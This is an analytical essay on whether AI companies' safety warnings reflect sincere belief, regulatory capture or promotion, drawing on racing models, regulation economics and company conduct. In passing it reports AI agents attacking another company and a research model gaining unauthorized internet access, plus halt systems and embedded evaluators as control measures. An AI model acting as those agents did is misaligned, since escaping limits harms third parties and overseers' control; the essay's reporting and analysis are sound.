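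An unenforced promise about pace would fail if the companies faced the choice only once, since each does better by breaking it. It could hold if they face the choice repeatedly and each keeps the promise only as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, because both then race. If each round counts for a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d), which exceeds the gain when d is more than one half. But each company must be able to see what the other is doing, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. The promise also fails if winning one round decides the whole race, as some people expect of AI that can improve itself.

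Sacks is right that such agreements carry a danger, because two companies that fix prices face the same payoffs as two that slow down for safety. The extra point each company gets when both slow down might come from a lower risk of disaster, which benefits everyone, or from weaker competition, which comes at customers' expense.

His preferred remedy, liability, is also a kind of penalty. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, so injured people will not have to prove that the maker was careless. If a company expected racing to cost it enough in court, it would slow down. Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

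### What racing models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams share a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they don't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

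Suppose n teams are competing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But the team also takes on extra risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

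With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. With five teams, it follows 80% of the time. If two teams dislike each other only half as much, so that e is one half, the risk disappears. With e back at 1, letting the two teams know each other's capabilities raises the risk from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival reduces safety to stay ahead.

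Armstrong and his coauthors conclude that it would help to reduce hostility between teams and to have fewer of them, for instance by encouraging groups to merge. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting fewer competitors, and a company with that aim could cite this argument whether or not it cared about safety.

The model leaves out a lot. It has one contest with one prize, only the winner can cause a disaster, safety only slows a team down, and no government punishes carelessness. Real AI companies sell one AI system after another to customers who pay for reliability. *AI races*, an unpublished paper by Ord, argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because they would all prefer other arrangements, such as drawing lots over who drops out, to a probable disaster.

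Grace (2023) points out that going slowly may be best for a single developer even if others don't, depending on how much safety the extra time adds and how bad it is to fall behind. In the two-company game, racing alone could then be worth 2.5 instead of 4, because the racer might destroy itself too. Each company would then prefer to pace as long as its rival did, so assurance that the rival was pacing would be enough without a fine.

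Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, including through people misusing AI, at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that should not find racing alone very attractive, which is awkward for the explanation that the warnings are sincere. One answer is that a company gets all the profit from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates.

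The economist Gan (2026) builds a model around this answer in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost. Gan also considers the voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It includes safety audits but no limit on speed, so in the model the race continues as before.

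These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a strength of competition that would make companies race that fast. The model therefore shows what would follow if companies were racing for a prize, but not whether they are. Sacks might like one of its results. If every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real open releases come late and help foreign rivals.

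There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for more money. Each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

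The researchers had expected people to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's last move did. Other things being equal, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers looked for this effect after their planned tests had failed, and it reached statistical significance in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a careless AI company would endanger other people.

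### Rules that hurt rivals more

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry with enough influence will try to use the government's coercive power to keep out new competitors. When Stigler wrote, for example, the federal board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. An industry usually prefers this protection to a cash subsidy, which it would have to share with every newcomer.

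Industries also seek rules against substitutes for what they sell. In the early 1930s, when railroads were losing business to trucks, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

AI's closest equivalent to the truck is the open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run. Sacks accused Anthropic in July 2026 of wanting to restrict such models because it "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He mentioned Cursor, a coding-tool startup that had built on the open Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

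Stigler knew that industries do not get everything they want from politics. Small companies have more influence with legislators than their size would suggest. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8%. Stigler also recognized that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, only burden an industry, but he called them exceptions. An essay in ProMarket says he overclaimed, most clearly in his famous line about industries acquiring regulation.

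Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained why people who want a law for selfish reasons do better when others want it for moral ones. When he joined a White House office in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected businesses to oppose the costly ones, but some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, his 1983 article, compares this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because bars are their competition. Sacks accuses one AI company of playing both parts. Yandle's theory helps explain why a law passes, but it can't settle whether the law is good, because the Baptists may be right about drinking even if the bootleggers get rich.

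Suppose a law requires tests and reports that cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million, which could easily be more than the smaller company's profit. If the smaller company gives up, the larger one gains overall as long as the customers it picks up are worth more than $10 million a year. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

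Regulation in other industries has burdened small firms more than large ones, whether or not anyone planned it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a new medicine works is expensive, and established drug companies can bear that cost far better than small innovators can. In banking, many small banks closed after the US tightened its rules in 2010. Peltzman accepts that such rules can still do more good than harm.

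Anthropic replies that it has asked for the opposite. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) points out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, and says that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. Under such a rule, the $50 million company in the example would pay nothing. The worst-off company would be one just above the threshold, which would pay 2% of its revenue. This exemption is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush startups with paperwork. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) warns that a threshold lawmakers set today may catch smaller companies later.

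Amodei also argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. That is true of startups that buy access to Claude, but Sacks is talking about startups that take a free model and train it further, which are competitors or at least lost customers. Amodei has said he wants rules that address the specific risks of open models while leaving room for them. The burden those rules impose would be better evidence about regulatory capture than any revenue exemption.

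Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, observes that restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues instead that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general laws on injury, fraud and contract. A few big companies care a lot about the details of a technical law, while each member of the public loses too little from a bad one to fight it. On this argument, even an honest warning can lead to a law that serves those companies. But general law mostly acts after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback if the first accident could be a catastrophe.

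### Danger as advertising

A company's frightening claims about AI can also make the company look good. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a pitch for Anthropic as the only company "worrying out loud". Anthropic had updated Claude the same day, and Quartz called the timing "marketing-grade", though it acknowledged that the argument might be sincere. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, because a company that constantly updates its products will often do so on a day its chief executive publishes something.

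Other people in the industry complain that the warnings are terrible advertising. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei for turning the public against AI, which Baker feared was making business difficult. Kahn notes that the public's dislike of AI has contributed to opposition to new data centers. The same warning might impress people who buy Anthropic's shares and annoy people who live near a data center, whose anger affects the whole industry.

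Companies may also think that some warnings are bad for sales. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that both Amodei and Altman toned down their predictions of job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares. That timing would be odd if talk of danger reliably attracted investors. But those predictions were about jobs, and a month later Amodei published an essay warning that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the entire internet. Executives may have learned that investors would rather hear about immense power than about unemployment, or Amodei may have changed his mind only about jobs.

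He answered Baker that people already distrust companies and governments, and that no marketing campaign will change this. He wrote that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would look like a trick, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Until then, he thinks honesty about risks is right in itself and no worse, perhaps better, for public trust than avoiding the subject. This is a reasonable defense, but it also gives him a commercial reason for the warnings, since a company benefits if people trust it.

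### The race to the top

Anthropic has a theory of how its commercial success makes AI safer, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". His November essay describes how this works in hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure, and rivals can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei stresses that the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

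In the two-company game, the race to the top adds a reward for pacing. If recruits and customers made that reward worth more than 1 point, pacing would be the dominant strategy even without a fine. Their goodwill may well be worth that much for practices that cost little, such as publishing a safety policy. It is much less likely to make up for losing a lead worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so Amodei still needs a law on pace.

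He admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. The hiring story is his own account, though, and he doesn't say how many practices spread this way. He also can't observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

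Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace because, he writes, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. For instance, Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf also objects that Anthropic can revise the proposals when they get in its way.

Karpf is especially skeptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks have those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees around them, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned the same, the money would come from people deeply invested in the company. He thinks they would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

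The objection about pay is a good one, and it would still apply under a law that didn't change who pays. Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei has asked for binding law, and by June he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. The remaining objection is that Anthropic has too much say over what the law contains.

### DuPont and the tobacco companies

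Other industries have faced evidence that their products were dangerous. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the science and fought regulation for years. In 1986 it endorsed international limits. The following year governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which cut CFC production, and in 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

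DuPont had good scientific and commercial reasons to change its mind. Researchers had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. CFCs were also cheap and many companies made them, while DuPont was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes, which few customers would buy unless the law forced them to. Historians still argue about which reasons mattered more, but the ozone layer began to recover, so a rule that suited the biggest producer also protected the public.

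People could trust the case for that rule without taking DuPont's word for it, because university and government scientists had found and measured the danger. With AI, much of the evidence comes from inside the companies. DuPont also had a replacement to sell, whereas AI companies are asking for limits on the product they hope to keep selling. Anthropic might answer that carefully built AI is the replacement, but then it has a commercial interest much like DuPont's.

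People usually expect a company to deny that its product is dangerous, as the tobacco companies did. In January 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer accumulated, they ran an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. They then spent decades paying for research and publicity that kept the question looking open. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 2006 a federal judge, relying heavily on the companies' internal documents, ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public.

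Compared with this, an AI company that warns people about its product deserves some credit. But Philip Morris, the tobacco market leader, later stood to gain from regulation too, and it supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Several rivals opposed the law, partly because limits on advertising would make it harder to catch up with Philip Morris's Marlboro brand.

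### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose an executive says, "Our next model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the government should test every model like it." A sincere executive would say this to get a rule that binds rivals too. One who wanted to capture the regulator would say it because the tests would be expensive. A promoter would say it because it makes the model sound extraordinary. All three would use much the same words, so we cannot determine the executive's motive from the wording.

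Suppose we think a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would issue the warning. After hearing it, we should put the chance that the company is sincere at 53%, up from 50%. If the company instead does something that 40% of sincere companies but only 5% of insincere ones would do, the chance rises to 89%.

Economists call such an act a costly signal. Let B be what the company gains if people conclude that it is sincere, such as the trust of lawmakers, customers and recruits. The act separates the two types of company when

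cost to a sincere company < B < cost to an insincere company.

A costly act, such as delaying a model, can distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one if only the sincere company finds it worthwhile. The net cost can be lower for a sincere company because it also values avoiding the danger. Suppose that a delay would lose any company $2 billion in sales, but that a sincere company values the added safety at $1.5 billion. The delay then has a net cost of $0.5 billion for the sincere company and $2 billion for the insincere one. If a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion, only the sincere company will delay. If it is worth $3 billion, both will, and the delay no longer distinguishes them even though it is just as expensive. We therefore need to know what a company gained from a sacrifice as well as how much it gave up.

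A sincere company can also fail the test. If slowing down alone would only let a reckless rival take the lead, a company that fully believes its own warnings may keep racing, as in the two-company game. Even a costly signal is evidence only of what a company believes, and people have made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Some observations would favor one explanation over another more clearly than any statement could:

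| What we might observe | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The company keeps supporting a limit on pace after a rival overtakes it | Sincere belief, since the limit would now protect the rival's lead |
| It supports rules that bind itself and spare small competitors | Not capture, unless the rules reach those competitors later |
| It wants tight limits on open models but resists equally strict ones on its own | Capture |
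| It warns mostly around launches and share sales, and about power more than defects | Promotion |
| It publishes failures that make its product look unreliable | Not promotion |
| It gives up sales or time without seeking publicity for doing so | Sincere belief |
| Its private documents match what it says in public | Sincere belief; the tobacco companies' documents did not |

Amodei's record on the first of these tests is mixed. He was already asking Congress for AI regulation in 2023, when Anthropic was a far smaller company, so his support for rules in general does not depend on being ahead. But in January 2026 he still saw room for only a slight moderation in the pace of AI, and by the time he called for a real slowdown in September, Anthropic had risen to first place. He says he changed his mind because of two things that did happen. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and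 in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face.

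## What companies did when caution had a price

OpenAI once limited how much its investors could earn. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it needed outside money in 2019, it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic has, and ending the nonprofit's control. It agreed to keep the nonprofit in control in May 2025, after former employees objected and the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. The conversion went through that October and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors. It received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received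 about 27%.

Keeping the cap would have been expensive. SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading a $40 billion funding round, could have cut the round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI's leaders may still believe their warnings, since people who think the world is safer with their company in the lead will also want the money to keep it there. But the cap was a promise about who would benefit from AI, and OpenAI gave it up for commercial reasons after six years. The attorneys general did secure one safeguard, which lets a safety committee of the nonprofit stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk standards.

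PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, considers Anthropic's structure simpler because it is a single company. Anthropic has changed its promises too, though.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic's best-known commitment, in its 2023 safety policy, was to stop training or releasing models if their dangerous abilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped this unilateral commitment and instead promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors kept going.

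Kaplan's argument is the same as in the two-company game, where a company that slows down alone gets the worst result. That was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and got credit for it. A promise to stop requires nothing of a company until the time to stop comes near, and a company that can revoke the promise may never have to keep it. Removing the promise is hard to explain as promotion, because it was bad publicity for a company that sells itself as careful. The removal is consistent both with a company that worries about AI but won't give up its position over it and with one that doesn't worry much.

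Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight safety commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023. Their detailed rubric gave credit only for what a company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Some of those 11 may have protected their weights but kept the details secret for security reasons, and outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that neglected the problem.

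The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. Its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* used 33 indicators in six areas and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it isn't a neutral examiner, and both sets of scores predate the events of 2026. Both also mostly measure documents, so a company could score well on them without ever having given up a sale.

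### Selling shares, or waiting to

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale on June 1, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said this gave it the option to go public, depending on market conditions. Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, the company made its filing public on October 26, and the shares began trading on November 19.

ABC News valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading, but Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a figure almost half a trillion dollars lower at practically the same share price. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives about 18 billion shares for the first and 13.4 billion for the second. The larger count probably includes shares that the company has promised to employees and others but not yet issued.

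Anthropic's revenue had surged to $16.3 billion, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 and that the company lost $42 billion that year.

OpenAI is still private, and its figures come mostly from leaks. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that it ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue. That figure combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use the products over a year, so it isn't comparable to the revenue in Anthropic's filing. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, which Landymore says is more than Anthropic's total operating losses to date. If so, most of Anthropic's $42 billion loss must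 have come from something other than operations, such as accounting charges that grow with the company's value.

Amodei could believe his warnings and still take his company public, because he thinks a leading company has more influence over the others, and leading takes money. But going public makes later caution more expensive. If the company is worth $1.75 trillion, an announcement that lowers its share price by 1% costs shareholders $17.5 billion.

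Altman did the opposite and delayed OpenAI's IPO. The day before Amodei's September essay appeared, Altman told *Fortune* that the turmoil over safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He said OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as happy to do this work as a private company. Berkowitz and Phifer thought his decision put Amodei in a difficult position, since both companies had been expected to sell shares in 2026 and Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

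In *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO*, Hetzscholdt (2026) concludes that safety was only part of the reason for the pause, and also lists enormous computing costs, mounting losses, volatile valuations and opposition to data centers. Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether executives find it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present problems.

Later events give some support to the financial explanation. In October OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. In early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Landymore cites a *Financial Times* report that the company was having trouble completing a $20 billion round, even after lowering its target. But OpenAI's revenue did not flatten until the end of September. When Altman spoke,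 the company had just grown by 50% in a quarter, which would have appealed to investors, though he may have seen the slowdown coming.

OpenAI can easily reverse the postponement, so it gave up nothing permanently. By December, according to Landymore, it was trying to improve its finances for an offering. The postponement is weak evidence of sincerity, though stronger evidence than another essay would have been.

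### Products and customers given up

Anthropic gave up sales of Claude Mythos Preview by restricting the model in April 2026, so that selected organizations could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that on June 2 the company extended the program, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without similar safeguards.

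Altman called the restricted release brilliant marketing, but an outside review suggests that the danger was not invented. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

The restriction also didn't last. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. So Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of a widely discussed model. A sincere company would accept that delay, but a clever advertiser might too, since the wait made the model look more impressive. The general release came eight days after the draft registration for the share sale, but the safeguards could have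 been ready by then anyway.

The dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons has gone on longer, and Anthropic has less to gain from it. Its defense contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1% of the revenue in its filing. But the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can drive away other customers. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, Nolan reports, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

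Anthropic did not back down when the government carried out its threat, which suggests it was not bluffing. Its refusal is some of the better evidence that the company will lose business over a principle. But that principle is about how governments use AI, so the refusal is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would hold back a more powerful model because it might escape control.

### Pauses in training

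OpenAI announced the first of its two training pauses on August 18, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before staff or customers can use a model, OpenAI also requires a review and a safety case, a written argument from evidence that the model is safe enough.

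Eleven days is a real loss for a company with OpenAI's expenses, but both pauses followed failures. A company that has just lost control of its agents has good reason to pause even if it thinks talk of extinction is nonsense, because a second accident could bring lawsuits and new laws. The pauses count against the idea that OpenAI's warnings are advertising, since admitting that a model escaped its enclosure makes the product look unreliable. They are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do before an accident.

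Altman backed pacing in September but said it did not mean stopping. AI progress would still be rapid, he wrote, but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs", according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Outsiders cannot check this promise because they cannot see how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing new models during the autumn. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 about a week later.

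The more telling case is Anthropic, which delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also pushed back its release schedule, according to VandeHei and Allen.

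StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Commenter Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was taking other costly steps, including moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to alignment and safety work.

Amodei revealed the delay after the share sale, too late to help sell shares at the offering price, so promotion is a poor explanation. Regulatory capture is a better one, because the announcement came in an essay asking for a law, and lawmakers are more likely to listen to a company that has already acted. Anthropic also benefits directly from the delay. Better security protects its most valuable property from theft, so part of what it calls caution would be good business anyway. A delay in pretraining also need not stop the company from improving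 its existing models.

Anthropic's conduct also falls short of the law that Amodei proposes.

| | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next one | 60 to 90 days | 14 days, as an experiment, for models that advance the frontier |
| Outside evaluators | Mandatory at frontier developers | Has begun working with them |
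| Limits on pace | Government power to block training or releases | One delay of at least six weeks, which Anthropic can end when it chooses |

The two-company game predicts this gap for a sincere company, which would accept a long wait if its rivals had to wait too. A company that wanted credit for a law it expected never to pass would behave the same way. The 14-day wait doesn't show which explanation is true, because Anthropic can drop it at any time and gives up less than a quarter of what it would under the shortest wait in the proposal.

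Some critics think even the six-week delay is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, but he still calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. He adds that at other times circumstances leave the company no choice, so outsiders can't credit or blame it.

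### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Before September 2026, a company could let outsiders test its models without letting them into the building. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to the idea on its own, and OpenAI soon did the same.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has done the most of this work in public. It had already persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. Companies evidently do not need to agree much about the danger to let in evaluators, since Meta took part even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects a coordinated slowdown and says each company should ensure its own safety.

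In May, METR also criticized Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI doing AI research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic then gave METR much closer access. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks there between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money. This partly answers Karpf's question about who would pay evaluators, since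 donors can do so for as long as they are willing.

METR tested whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one capability index, and METR compared how fast the company's models had climbed it before and after October 2025. They climbed 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was only 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

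From this and its other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the report to mean that fully self-improving AI might be less than a year away, and stressed that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. METR's range is too wide to give that conclusion much support, but even the low end means Anthropic has sped up while asking everyone to slow down.

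METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, a reason consistent with both worry about a race and a wish to protect trade secrets. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had happened and to describe the important ones, so the public knows what kind of evidence is missing. METR adds that much of this evidence could support more than one interpretation.

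In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the company's data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

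The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed.

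Private documents that contradicted a company's public statements did great damage to the tobacco industry. The difference between Anthropic's private and public statements is much smaller, and concerns how confident it was about a number close to 2. It also runs against the promotion theory, because Anthropic made its AI sound less powerful than it might have been. A company trying to look calm, or to stay under its own threshold for a few more months, would have a motive for that wording. The public learned of the difference only because Anthropic had let METR read the private report, a risk most companies would not take. So far, embedded evaluators have caused Anthropic some embarrassment, and it has kept a veto over the details.

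### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's S-1 has an unusually long section on risk. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's share sale. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

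The length of the risk list in a registration statement proves little, because investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, and listing one takes little effort. It is more useful to compare the list with what Amodei tells people other than investors.

In public he has given odds of human extinction and said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet 6 to 12 months from September. In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and acknowledges that people within the company share the fear of existential risk. Anthropic is describing recognizably the same danger, but it says only that this "could" happen, so an investor can't tell whether the chance is one in five or one in a million.

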